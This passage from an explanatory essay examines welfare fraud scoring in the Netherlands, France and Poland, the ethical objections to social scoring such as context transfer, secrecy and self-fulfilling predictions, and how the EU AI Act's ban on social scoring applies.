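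Under that rule, a random check could have ruined a family just as thoroughly, but the biased selection made some families much more likely than others to face that risk. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reported that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely to be selected for checks. If repayment had been proportional, the discrimination would still have been unlawful, but most of its victims would have faced an unpleasant inquiry and a small bill.

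Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the next month, though Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election in March. The state offered each affected parent at least €30,000, and the compensation programme has cost billions of euros. In 2022 the government acknowledged institutional racism in the tax authority.

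### The judgment against SyRI

While the affair was unfolding, a court in The Hague was considering a broader system. SyRI (System Risk Indication) let Dutch public bodies link their records on people's work, taxes, property, debts, benefits and much else. Software compared the linked records with a risk model and flagged the people who stood out. The authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods and did not tell people they had been flagged. In 2019 the newspaper de Volkskrant reported that SyRI had not uncovered a single new case of fraud.

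Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued the state. On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020).

The court accepted the state's argument that detecting fraud is a "pressing social need", as OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* notes with some disappointment. But a law that interferes with privacy must also strike a fair balance between its aim and the intrusion, and SyRI's law did not. The state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so the court could not check whether the system discriminated, and a resident could not challenge a report. According to Bastiaans, Barkhuysen and Jak (2020), the law also failed to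 respect purpose limitation, which restricts the use of data to the purpose for which it was collected, and data minimisation, which allows only as much data as that purpose requires.

The court objected to the SyRI law because it let large amounts of data flow into a system no outsider could inspect. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone, and it did not forbid governments from scoring claimants. The state did not appeal.

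### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

Rotterdam gave outsiders much more access to its system than the national government did. In 2022 it gave Lighthouse Reports the model it had used to score people on welfare, and Lighthouse and the magazine WIRED published their analysis in 2023. The city also accidentally disclosed real training records in the code of a file that was supposed to contain only charts.

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam gave each of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients a score between 0 and 1 and investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. Some only had to send in documents, but others had investigators in their homes, reportedly going through the laundry and counting toothbrushes to see who lived there.

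The model consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree was a series of up to nine questions about a person, such as whether they were female, and the answers determined a number. Later trees corrected the errors of earlier ones, and the model combined the trees' numbers into the score. The questions drew on 315 pieces of information, including age, sex, neighbourhood, past relationships, mental health, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance.

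The journalists isolated the effect of each fact by scoring two copies of the records that differed only in that fact. People were 2.2 times as likely to fall in the riskiest tenth when their records showed poor Dutch instead of good Dutch, and 1.25 times as likely when they were listed as women instead of men. Combinations of facts had much larger effects. The chance of being flagged was more than five times as high for an invented migrant mother as for an invented single Dutch man.

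Age had the greatest influence on the score, and younger people received higher, less favourable scores. But the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.

The journalists did not have the results of the investigations, so they could not test whether the model was wrong more often about women or migrants. A group that breaks the rules more often would get higher scores even from a perfectly accurate model, but this is a weaker defence for scoring people by language, because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selecting people by language as indirect discrimination by origin.

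When Rotterdam investigated benefit claimants at random, it found a breach in about 21 percent of cases. Its internal evaluation found its scoring model 50 percent better than random selection, which implies a hit rate of around 31 percent. At that rate, about two-thirds of the people the model flagged would have broken no rule, and the "fraud" label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating. One expert called the model "essentially random guessing", which seems a little harsh, but the improvement was small for a model that used 315 facts about each person's life, many of them unrelated to whether a claim was correct. The EU's guidelines on social scoring include examples that closely resemble this use of information from one part of life to judge people in another.

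Rotterdam paused the model in 2021, the Pulitzer Center reports, after auditors found that residents could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data could produce biased results. The city had changed the inputs four times but could not remove the bias.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair one

Amsterdam's welfare department was determined to avoid these failures when it began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. The model was meant to replace the caseworkers who decided which new applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a higher share of real errors and save €2.4 million a year.

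Smart Check used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. It left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. Amsterdam chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the system in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate it, and a third would decide. The city also tested for bias and consulted privacy officials and the firm Deloitte.

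The city's Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded officials to drop some of the model's inputs but then called for the project to end. It wrote in March 2022 that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was "disproportionate". When fraud is that rare, most of the people flagged by even a fairly accurate model would be honest.

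The first version of the model was biased. Lighthouse Reports, which analysed Smart Check too, published the following results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
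| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests a bias against Dutch applicants, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applications in this data deserved investigation, compared with 47 percent of the Dutch ones. As with credit scores, no realistic model can make every row equal when the underlying rates differ like this. The city chose to equalise the second row, so that each group would bear the same share of needless investigations.

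It did this by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted more than others. Cases where people with non-Western nationalities had made serious errors counted for less, and cases where they had done nothing wrong counted for more. The weights for Western nationalities changed in the opposite direction. In tests the gap almost disappeared, and the model seemed about 20 percent more accurate than the caseworkers.

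In the spring and summer of 2023 the city tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

The model flagged too many people because its threshold was far too low for ordinary applicants. More than half the cases in its training data were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of people. A higher threshold would have fixed the problem. Nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed, though chance may account for part of it, since 1,600 applications is a small sample once divided into groups.

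The project's manager wanted another year to improve the model. But in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a biased algorithm. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city's register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claim that it judges applications better than staff do.

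Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had argued that adjusting Smart Check could not fix it. Removing the bias against migrants as a whole might leave a bias against migrant women, and then against migrant women in certain areas. Reweighting did make the model less fair to full-time parents. But the city had also found in tests that its caseworkers, who now do the selecting again, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than officials. Amsterdam was right to stop using a model that performed no better than its caseworkers, but stopping did not help the people those caseworkers wrongly flag.

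### France and Poland

Every month the French family benefits agency, CNAF, scores the files of more than 13 million households for their risk of a large overpayment. In October 2024, fifteen organisations challenged the score before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. They argued that it breaches data protection law and discriminates against poor and disabled people. Ten more organisations joined in January 2026, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), a statement by La Quadrature du Net, the digital rights group leading the case. France's human rights ombudsman had already sided with them in an opinion to the court. CNAF introduced a new model in January 2026 and published its source code, but by February it had not answered a request for the older model challenged in the case, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026). As of January, the organisations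 expected a hearing in the spring and wanted the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

Poland scored unemployed people from 2014 to decide how much help they got. A job centre employee asked each person 24 questions, and a computer used the answers to assign one of three profiles. People with the third profile, rated furthest from work, could get very little of the training and job support on offer. They could not appeal or find out how the computer had scored them. Employees could overrule the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group that later joined the French case, campaigned against the system. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not a minister, had to decide what data job centres could collect for profiling. Poland's audit office had also found the system ineffective, and the government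 abolished it in 2019.

### The case for aiming checks

Governments reply that wrong payments are a real problem and that they cannot examine every claim closely. CNAF reported more than €508.8 million of detected fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million the year before, though better detection may explain part of the rise. Honest errors are a larger problem. In 2024, CNAF's checks found €1.68 billion in wrong payments, a quarter of which was owed to claimants, according to its *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026). Finding an overpayment early can also help the claimant, because the debt otherwise grows every month.

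Every other way of choosing whom to check has drawbacks. Until 2007 Amsterdam visited every applicant at home, which treated everyone alike but intruded on all of them. Random checks also treat everyone alike, but in Rotterdam almost four in five found nothing wrong. Tips depend on who has a hostile neighbour. In 1984 a Dutch welfare office cut off benefits to Albine Grumböck, a single mother of three, because a neighbour who worked at the office had secretly recorded a male friend's visits, but she won in court.

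The published hit rates measure different things, so they cannot rank one country against another:

| How officials chose whom to check | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam, at random | Any breach, deliberate or not | About 21% |
| Rotterdam, by score | Any breach, deliberate or not | About 31% (implied) |
| Amsterdam, by caseworkers | Evidence of wrongdoing | Under 50% |
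| France, at random, 2022–23 | Overpayment of at least €600 lasting at least six months | 18% |
| France, by score, 2024 | Formal finding of fraud | 7% |

The two French figures do not show that the score does worse than chance, because fraud is much rarer than overpayment. CNAF now plans to compare the score's results with random selection and with checking the households that receive the most money. It should have made that comparison years ago, because the previous model had been in use since 2019. The American state of Michigan has the worst record, having falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. When the state reviewed cases that its software had decided alone, it found no fraud in 93 percent of them.

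CNAF's new model addresses some of the earlier criticism. It was trained on 12,000 randomly chosen files rather than on past suspicions, and it uses logistic regression, like a textbook credit score. CNAF left out nationality, sex and address, and the final list of inputs includes no disability benefit. The model still targets poorer households. CNAF calls this unavoidable because the benefits most prone to error depend on income, and adds that random checks would fall more heavily on people with no income. That is a reasonable defence of checking paperwork, but it is less convincing for home visits, almost half of which were triggered by the score in 2024.

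The Council of Europe has urged governments since 2017 to abandon targeting models, according to notes from a working group of CNAF's ethics committee. NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* reports that in May 2026 a Dutch commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

Preventing errors in claims would leave fewer for a score to find. Since March 2025 the French system has used employers' records to fill in claimants' income on their forms, and CNAF expects this to cut overpayments considerably. In its data, the odds of a large overpayment were about 70 percent lower when a legal guardian managed a claimant's file, which CNAF attributes to the help these claimants get with their forms. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. CNAF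 already uses its data to tell people about benefits they may be missing.

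## Which features make a score harmful?

If Amsterdam's Smart Check model had passed its trial, some people would have no further objections, because they think any accurate prediction is fair to use. Others would still ask where the data came from, what happened to the people the model flagged, and what those people could do about it.

Most of these objections concern eight features: use of a score outside its original context, disproportionate consequences, secrecy, the lack of any alternative to the scorer, reliance on one score by many decision-makers, judgment of people by their group's record, predictions that help cause what they predict, and penalties for lawful conduct. Most of these features matter even when the score is accurate.

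### Is anything that predicts fair to use?

American car insurers have long argued that accurate predictions are enough to justify their prices. Under the industry's principle of actuarial fairness, customers should pay according to the claims the company expects from them, whatever the reason for those claims. In the early 1990s insurers began using credit records to set prices, and some customers' premiums doubled. The sociologist Barbara Kiviat studied the resulting political fight in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), using more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings.

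State regulators came to accept that the scores predicted claims, but they also wanted to know why. Insurers suggested that people who are careless about bills are careless about driving too. The insurance commissioner of Arkansas suggested instead that a driver on the minimum wage has to claim for a $500 repair, while a richer one pays for it and keeps the premium down. Both explanations fit the correlation, so it didn't settle whether the higher premiums fell on bad drivers or on poor people who might drive perfectly well.

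Legislators also considered why people had low scores. Some scoring models penalized customers when a lender had left part of their file blank. Twenty-nine states adopted all or part of a model law that requires insurers to make exceptions for people whose credit suffered because of events such as a serious illness, a death in the family or three months of involuntary unemployment.

Insurers correctly replied that charging these people less means charging others more. After polls suggested that Oregon voters would ban the practice in 2006, the industry spent $5 million campaigning to defend it. Few states have banned it outright.

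In *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, Kiviat asked a representative sample of Americans how fair it was for insurers and lenders to use different kinds of information, from credit scores to web browsing. Respondents made strong moral distinctions between kinds of data, even when told that the data predicted claims or defaults. Neither a survey nor a correlation can settle what is fair. Credit scores predict insurance claims, for example, but it is disputed whether that correlation reflects recklessness or poverty.

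In *The Ordinal Society* (2024), the sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy argue that rankings based on people's own recorded behaviour make unequal results look earned, which helps explain why the insurers' view is so persuasive. A high premium seems to be the customer's own doing, even if the record behind it mostly reflects a divorce or a factory closure.

Wang and colleagues question whether accurate predictions lead to good decisions. Decisions about people usually affect the outcome being predicted, whereas carrying an umbrella has no effect on the rain. One hospital model predicted that patients with asthma were at low risk of having to return, but their risk was low only because hospitals had been giving them intensive care. Cutting that care because of the prediction would have put them in danger.

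Wang and colleagues examined eight important uses of machine-learned prediction, including hiring, bail and child protection, and found at least partial evidence that all seven of their objections applied to each. They conclude that developers should have to justify such systems before using them, rather than critics having to prove harm afterwards. But much of the evidence was circumstantial, and some of the objections also apply to human judgment. For example, a manager who relies on instinct also struggles to define a good employee. The argument for shifting the burden of proof is good where a decision can seriously hurt someone, but it does not show that prediction is generally wrong.

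### Data from another part of life

A patient who tells a doctor about depression has not agreed to let the bank know. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) explains this intuition by tying privacy to the norms of each setting, which govern what information is appropriate to collect there and where it may go next. On this theory, moving information to another setting can violate privacy even if the information was never secret.

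Nissenbaum built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's book *Spheres of Justice*. Walzer accepts that some people will have more money and others more political power. But according to the encyclopedia entry *Complex Equality (Walzer)*, he holds that people should not receive one good merely because they have another, without regard to what the second good means. Winning an election, for instance, should not get someone better medical care. Context transfer can similarly make trouble in one part of life cause trouble in others.

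Citron and Pasquale describe, for example, how the Federal Trade Commission took action in 2008 against CompuCredit, an American card company, over an undisclosed scoring model that penalised customers for using their cards to pay for things like marriage counselling. People who expect counselling to count against them have a reason to avoid it, and the lender learned about it only because it handled the payment. Divorce may well often lead to missed payments, as the company could have argued, but that would not remove either problem.

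American bans on credit checks in hiring kept financial records out of decisions about work, as Walzer's rule seems to require, but they made it harder for Black job-seekers to find work. Early American lenders transferred reputation from one context to another when they let a man with little property borrow because his neighbours thought him honest.

It is also hard to say where one context ends. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) points out that credit card records and welfare payments could count as one context, since both involve flows of money, or as two. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) notes that raw data such as GPS coordinates can escape the norms entirely because they appear to have no meaning. A review of Walzer's book in The New York Review of Books complains that he never fully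 describes a society arranged on his principles, and argues that he could not.

Walzer's rule does at least suggest a useful question: what is the good at stake for? A business licence is meant to show that someone can run a business lawfully and safely. Suining's D grade could leave residents without a licence because they had an unauthorised child, which has nothing to do with how they would run a business. China's court blacklist is easier to defend when it stops people from buying luxuries with money they owe someone else.

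### Consequences that are too heavy

The Dutch parents had to repay a whole year's childcare benefit because of a small gap in their paperwork. That penalty was disproportionate even if officials were right about the gap, so better data would not have helped them.

Proportionality is harder to apply to predictions, because the person may not have done anything yet. One approach is to compare the harm to people flagged wrongly with the good that comes from flagging others correctly. Let p be the score's precision, B the benefit of acting on a correct flag, and C the cost to a person flagged by mistake. Acting on the flags does more good than harm only if:

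p × B > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to C / B < p / (1 − p)

For the total benefit to exceed the total harm at Rotterdam's precision of about 31 percent, the harm to each innocent person flagged had to be less than 45 percent of the benefit from each correct flag. A request for one more document probably meets that test, but a search of someone's home may not. At a precision of 15 percent, the limit falls to 18 percent. The formula compares only totals, however, and people may reasonably refuse to suffer a serious harm just because others gain more.

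Wang and colleagues likewise want stronger justification as the stakes rise. They see little wrong with a travel agency predicting who might want a holiday and sending them advertisements, though courts use a similar method to decide whom to detain. They also demand more justification for imposing a burden, such as detention, than for allocating an opportunity, such as a university place.

A heavy consequence can be proportionate. Refusing a mortgage can change an applicant's life, but lenders can't be expected to make loans they think will lose money.

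### Secrecy and the fear of gaming

Citron and Pasquale argue that people need different rights at each stage of scoring. People should be able to inspect and correct the data a scorer collects. The calculation should normally be public, but experts should review it confidentially where trade secrets deserve protection. People should also know when someone passes on their score. Systems used in important areas such as employment, insurance and health care should need a licence and regular audits.

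They also suggest two tools. One is a permanent log of the inferences behind each score, which an independent expert could check. The other is a simulator that shows how a person's score would change if, say, a bill went unpaid for another month. Canada's immigration service has a similar tool that lets people estimate how a graduate degree or better French would affect their chance of qualifying for permanent residence.

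Risk scores in criminal courts show why such rights matter. Wang and colleagues report that errors in criminal records have led to wrong scores from COMPAS, and that defendants could not change or challenge the information it used. They found no satisfactory way to contest a decision in any of the eight cases they studied. They think this is partly because explanations and appeals take staff time, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive.

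Scorers reply that people would cheat if they knew the formula. Citron and Pasquale partly agree. If everyone knew that four credit accounts was the ideal number, people desperate for a loan would make sure they had four. But they argue that most of the evidence in a credit file is hard to fake. A borrower who raises their score by paying every bill on time for five years has become a better risk.

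Other scores are much easier to game. The COMPAS questionnaire includes questions such as whether the defendant agrees that some people need rough treatment to send them a message, and the defendant can give the answer that sounds better. Keeping the scoring secret does little to prevent this, because the better answer is obvious. Secrecy can also favour people who can pay for advice on how a system works.

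The argument that people will game a score if they know its rules is much stronger for fraud detection. If a shop told card thieves which details of their device had triggered the fraud alert, they would change those details and try again. This is a good reason not to publish the rules, but auditors can still see them in confidence, and a customer whose order is rejected can still ask a person to review it.

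### No way around the scorer

People can protect themselves from a bad scorer if they can go elsewhere. Wang and colleagues argue that a decision-maker with more power over someone should face more scrutiny. A job applicant can usually try other employers with different criteria, while a defendant awaiting trial faces one court.

Private scorers can be as hard to avoid as state ones. Wang and colleagues point to the SAT and GRE, admissions tests that many American students could not replace with another company's exam. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that firms control essential services such as transport and telecommunications, so losing access to one can do as much social and economic damage as losing a state service.

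Benefit claimants are the clearest example of people who cannot leave the system that scores them. A family wrongly flagged in the Netherlands had no other tax authority to ask for childcare money. Platform users can leave more easily, but they probably lose money by starting again, since a postcard dealer on eBay got lower prices when selling under new names.

However, some institutions work only because people can't avoid them. A debtor who could choose a more lenient court would have little reason to pay. Few people think courts are harmful just because they have no competitors, but their monopoly is a good reason to insist on hearings, explained decisions and appeals.

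### One mistake, repeated everywhere

A hiring manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is being foolish, but Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that she does not thereby wrong the people she turns away. They call a decision arbitrary if the evidence suggests it will not serve the decider's own aims. An applicant who complains about such a decision is in effect claiming that the employer has a duty to pursue its own interests efficiently. Creel and Hellman see no such general duty, although an employer may wrong applicants by breaking a promise or discriminating by race.

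Creel and Hellman think scoring is more harmful when many employers use the same system. Managers differ in their prejudices and whims, so a candidate rejected by one may be accepted by another. If they all buy the same software, it may reject the same person every time. By 2021, more than a third of the hundred largest American companies were using one firm, HireVue, to screen candidates. Creel and Hellman argue that shutting someone out of a whole area of life needs a justification even if the score is accurate, and that an arbitrary score provides none.

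Competition between software companies may not solve this, because systems trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. Creel and Hellman instead recommend some randomness. Suppose ten out of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One model finds all of them except Juan, while another finds all of them except Alice. The models are equally accurate, so an employer loses no accuracy by choosing between them at random for each decision. If ten employers all use the model that misses Juan, they all reject him. If each flips a coin to choose a model, the probability that all ten reject him is 1 in 1,024.

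Someone whose credit file wrongly lists a default needs a correction that reaches everyone who received the file. Randomness would not help them, since every sensible model would count the default against them. But if Creel and Hellman are right, the large gaps between American credit bureaus' scores for the same person may protect borrowers, because someone with a poor score at one bureau might get a loan from a lender that uses another.

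Some judgments have to be shared widely to be useful. A warning about a stolen card works best if every shop receives it, and China's court blacklist would achieve little if only one airline enforced it. But sharing a judgment widely also makes any mistake in it much worse, as it did for the lawyer who could not fly home because a judge thought his apology was insincere.

### Answering for other people's conduct

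Any statistical prediction about a person relies partly on what similar people did. A borrower's own late payment lowers their credit score, but the size of the drop depends on how other late payers behaved. Avoiding this entirely would mean giving up statistical prediction.

The objection is stronger when the facts describe someone's circumstances rather than their choices. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that models in many areas are hardly more accurate than simple ones based only on people's circumstances. Rotterdam's model gave people higher risk scores for speaking poor Dutch, which is weak evidence of whether they had reported their income honestly. An honest migrant could do nothing about how the other migrants in the data had behaved. If the group has long faced discrimination, the score also adds to its members' existing disadvantage.

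Yet most people accept a minimum driving age, which is a very crude way of judging people by group. Teenagers have more accidents, so the law makes all of them wait, including the careful ones. Wang and colleagues imagine an American state that replaces the age limit with a personal risk score. In their scenario, the score depends heavily on wealth and neighbourhood. Families can't plan because they don't know when their children will be allowed to drive, and other teenagers bully those who fail.

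In this story the more individual method is worse, because an age limit is public and predictable, and everyone who lives long enough gets past it. A rule based on nationality or ethnic origin can't be justified this way.

### Predictions that help to come true

A lender that charges risky borrowers more makes it harder for them to repay. Citron and Pasquale argue that once a score helps cause the trouble it predicts, its owner has to justify it morally and cannot claim to be merely describing the world. Wang and colleagues mention a similar effect in criminal justice, where setting higher bail because of predicted risk can make reoffending more likely.

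A score can cause some of the defaults it predicts, and the usual tests of accuracy can miss this. Suppose 100 of 1,000 borrowers would default at the normal interest rate. A score marks the whole group as risky, the lender raises their rate, and 120 default. If the lender checks the score against these results, the extra defaults make it look justified. To measure the harm from the higher rate, the lender would have to offer some similar borrowers the normal rate and compare the two groups.

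Predictions can also do good by prompting someone to prevent the predicted outcome. If a school identifies a student who is likely to drop out and offers help that keeps them enrolled, the prediction turns out wrong and the student is better off. eBay's seller ratings are also meant to change behaviour, by giving sellers a reason to be honest. A score's influence on behaviour is harmful if it makes the bad outcome more likely.

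### Penalties for lawful conduct

A score can discourage lawful behaviour without a legislature deciding in public to forbid it. Citron and Pasquale mention American political activists whom the authorities had marked as likely to commit crimes. They also cite a homeowner who asked for proof of who owned his mortgage, as campaigners had advised, and reportedly lost 40 points from his credit score. That is one person's account, and something else may have caused the drop, but people will be less willing to exercise a right if they believe it could stop them getting a loan.

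A score is more harmful when it punishes political criticism, because criticism is one way to correct an unfair scorer. The blacklisting of the journalist Liu Hu in China is one example. Deliveroo's attendance score similarly penalised riders who went on strike.

Some legal conduct can reasonably affect a score. A guest who leaves a rented flat filthy may have broken no law, but the next host has good reason to want to know. Other legal conduct is harder to interpret. Someone who applies for many loans may be desperate for money, but may also be comparing mortgage offers. When American legislators regulated insurance scores, many states told insurers to count a group of mortgage applications only once, so that customers would not pay more for shopping around. Penalties are hardest to defend when they punish conduct that a free society needs to protect, such as protest, worship, journalism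 and joining a union.

### Would people do any better?

Defenders of scoring can answer nearly all these objections by pointing to the flaws of human judgment. The prison psychiatrists in Illinois were on the whole no more accurate than Burgess's simple sums, and Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased too. A caseworker's hunch is also harder to inspect than a model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that formal prediction can make discrimination more visible, since investigators could analyse COMPAS in a way that would be difficult with hundreds of individual judges.

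This is a good reason not to abolish scores and go back to trusting the people who used to decide. But it doesn't excuse a harmful feature that the scorer could remove. For example, a bank with a secret formula could explain it without handing decisions back to a prejudiced manager.

As an alternative to both, Wang and colleagues suggest allocating scarce goods such as research grants by lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. This would be a terrible way to set bail, but it may be fairer than pretending to know which of two nearly identical proposals will succeed.

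### Five systems compared

The table compares five systems on the eight features. It covers Rongcheng's scheme before it became voluntary, the credit score as lenders use it, and Uber's rating in Europe when drivers could lose their accounts for low averages. The Dutch column combines the childcare benefits model with the checks and repayment rules that followed a flag. The ratings are rough judgments, and some are debatable.

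| Feature | Rongcheng's scheme | Chinese court blacklist | FICO-style score | Uber driver rating | Dutch benefits model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context transfer | Strong | Partial | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Disproportionate consequences | Weak | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Secrecy and weak contestability | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong |
| No way around the scorer | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong |
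| One score, many deciders | Partial | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Judgment by a group's record | Weak | Weak | Partial | Partial | Strong |
| Helps cause what it predicts | Weak | Partial | Strong | Weak | Partial |
| Penalties for lawful conduct | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Weak |

The credit score would get a strong rating for context transfer if the table covered its use by employers. Uber gets a partial rating for group judgment because prejudiced passengers can lower a driver's average, although the formula ignores race. The court blacklist doesn't predict anything, but a debtor who can't travel for work may find it harder to earn the money to repay the debt.

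The Dutch system did far more documented damage than Rongcheng's, although Rongcheng's looks most like the popular idea of social credit. Rongcheng had strong context transfer and covered every adult, but most people stood to lose only a discount or a deposit-free bicycle. The Dutch authorities used little information from unrelated parts of life, but they combined biased and secret selection with ruinous debts, and the families had no alternative. Counting strong ratings is also an unreliable way to rank the systems. The FICO-style score has more of them than Rongcheng's scheme, but it also helps many people borrow who might otherwise have had to persuade a bank manager.

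Several features do serious harm only in combination. Facebook kept its score for people who reported false news secret, but a low score only made their next report count for less. A stolen-card warning reaches many shops, but a mistake does limited harm if the customer can clear it up with a phone call. The total harm from mistakes depends roughly on how many people the scorer gets wrong, how much each of them loses, how many decision-makers repeat the mistake, and how long it takes to correct. If any of these is close to zero, the total will be small. Secrecy makes mistakes last longer, sharing a score spreads them, and the lack of an alternative keeps people from avoiding them. Using a score in a different context is often harmless when little is at stake, as when a good payment record gets someone a hotel room without a deposit.

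Other features make a score unjust even when it contains no mistakes. The Dutch repayment rule was unjust even to parents whose paperwork was incomplete. A rule that took five points from every resident of foreign descent would be unjust even if the city published it, allowed appeals and attached no other penalty. So would a small deduction for attending a lawful protest. More accurate data would only help a scorer apply such rules more thoroughly.

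### Does it matter if the state keeps the score?

Wang and colleagues say that governments need stronger justification than companies because their power depends on people accepting it as legitimate. They add that companies take on some of the same responsibility when they make decisions that seriously affect people's lives. In practice, governments and companies often score people together. Courts across the United States use COMPAS, a private company's product, and Chinese airlines and hotels enforce a court's blacklist. Genicot argues that a score is "social" because of how someone uses it, not because of anything in the score itself. This suggests considering what a scorer does before asking who owns it.

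State scorers are usually more dangerous than private ones because people can't leave them and because a government can attach one score to schooling, travel, benefits and policing. A private credit bureau with no real competitors has some of the same power, but a city library that keeps a list of people with overdue books does not, even though it is run by government. States may also have to answer for their scores in ways that companies do not. A Dutch court struck down the government's SyRI system for violating human rights, while Citron and Pasquale note that American constitutional guarantees of due process do not bind FICO or the credit bureaus.

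State ownership probably does matter in itself for one kind of score, the kind that ranks people as citizens. Suining did this when it published residents' good and bad deeds and graded the residents from A to D. A government that gives someone a bad grade implies that they have a lower standing in a community whose members are supposed to be equal, whereas a landlord's bad rating is only one person's opinion. The government's grade would be objectionable even if it had no other effect.

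## What does the law forbid?

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed legal ban on social scoring, which applies to both governments and companies. The Act is a 2024 regulation that sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a short list of practices, including social scoring (Article 5(1)(c)), sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, and imposes few or no requirements on the rest.

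### How the ban came to cover companies

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. Its draft banned social scoring only by public authorities or on their behalf, and only when a system judged people's "trustworthiness". It did not define that word, so an authority could have argued that its system measured something else, such as the risk of an overpayment.

Critics, including Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, mainly objected that the EU's proposed ban on social scoring applied only to public authorities. In June 2021, as FPF notes, the EU's data protection authorities welcomed the proposed ban but wanted it to cover companies too.

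The Council, which represents national governments, removed both limits in its December 2022 version. The European Parliament's June 2023 version added traits that a system had "inferred" about people, and the final text kept this addition too. The 2021 draft already contained the tests that separate forbidden scores from permitted ones (unrelated context and disproportionate treatment), and these hardly changed.

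Those tests became much more important once the word "trustworthiness" was removed, because almost any AI-generated score of a person now meets the ban's opening conditions, even one a bank uses to decide on a car loan.

### The conditions, one by one

The ban applies only if all of these are true:

- Someone sells, introduces or uses an AI system.
- The system evaluates or classifies people.
- It does so over a certain period of time.
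- It relies on their social behaviour or their personal characteristics.
- The resulting score leads to worse treatment.
- That treatment happens in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or it is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets each condition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

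Both the provider, which develops or markets the system, and the deployer, which uses it, can break the law. A provider can break it before anyone suffers, because the system only has to be capable of leading to the forbidden treatment. The Act does not cover systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, so a security service could use one to score people without breaching this ban.

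An evaluation can produce a number, a ranking or a label. Classification is broader and includes sorting people by age or height without judging them. In principle the ban protects only people, so it would not cover a European version of China's A-to-D company grades. The Commission would still apply the ban to a company's or school's score if the score sums up the behaviour of the employees or pupils and directly affects them.

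The words "over a certain period of time" exclude a single rating based on one specific situation. The Commission looks at the period the data covers and sets no minimum, so a model that runs only once, on five years of someone's records, would seem to meet this condition. The guidelines give the example of a refugee camp that uses cameras and motion sensors to track people over time and judge who might try to leave.

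Social behaviour includes volunteering, paying debts, using services and obeying traffic rules. Personal characteristics include income, address, health, reliability and type of car. A characteristic may be known, such as an age on a form, or the system may infer or predict it. The Commission notes that the difference can affect how accurate and fair a score is, because people can usually verify a known fact but not a guess. Probably every reputation score uses at least some of this information.

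A score can "lead to" worse treatment under the AI Act without being the sole cause. The Act's ban can still apply when an official weighs the score alongside other facts, if the score plays a sufficiently important role in the decision. This makes the ban broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, under which a real human review was enough for Uber to win against one of its dismissed drivers. Such a review would not by itself exempt a system from the AI Act's ban.

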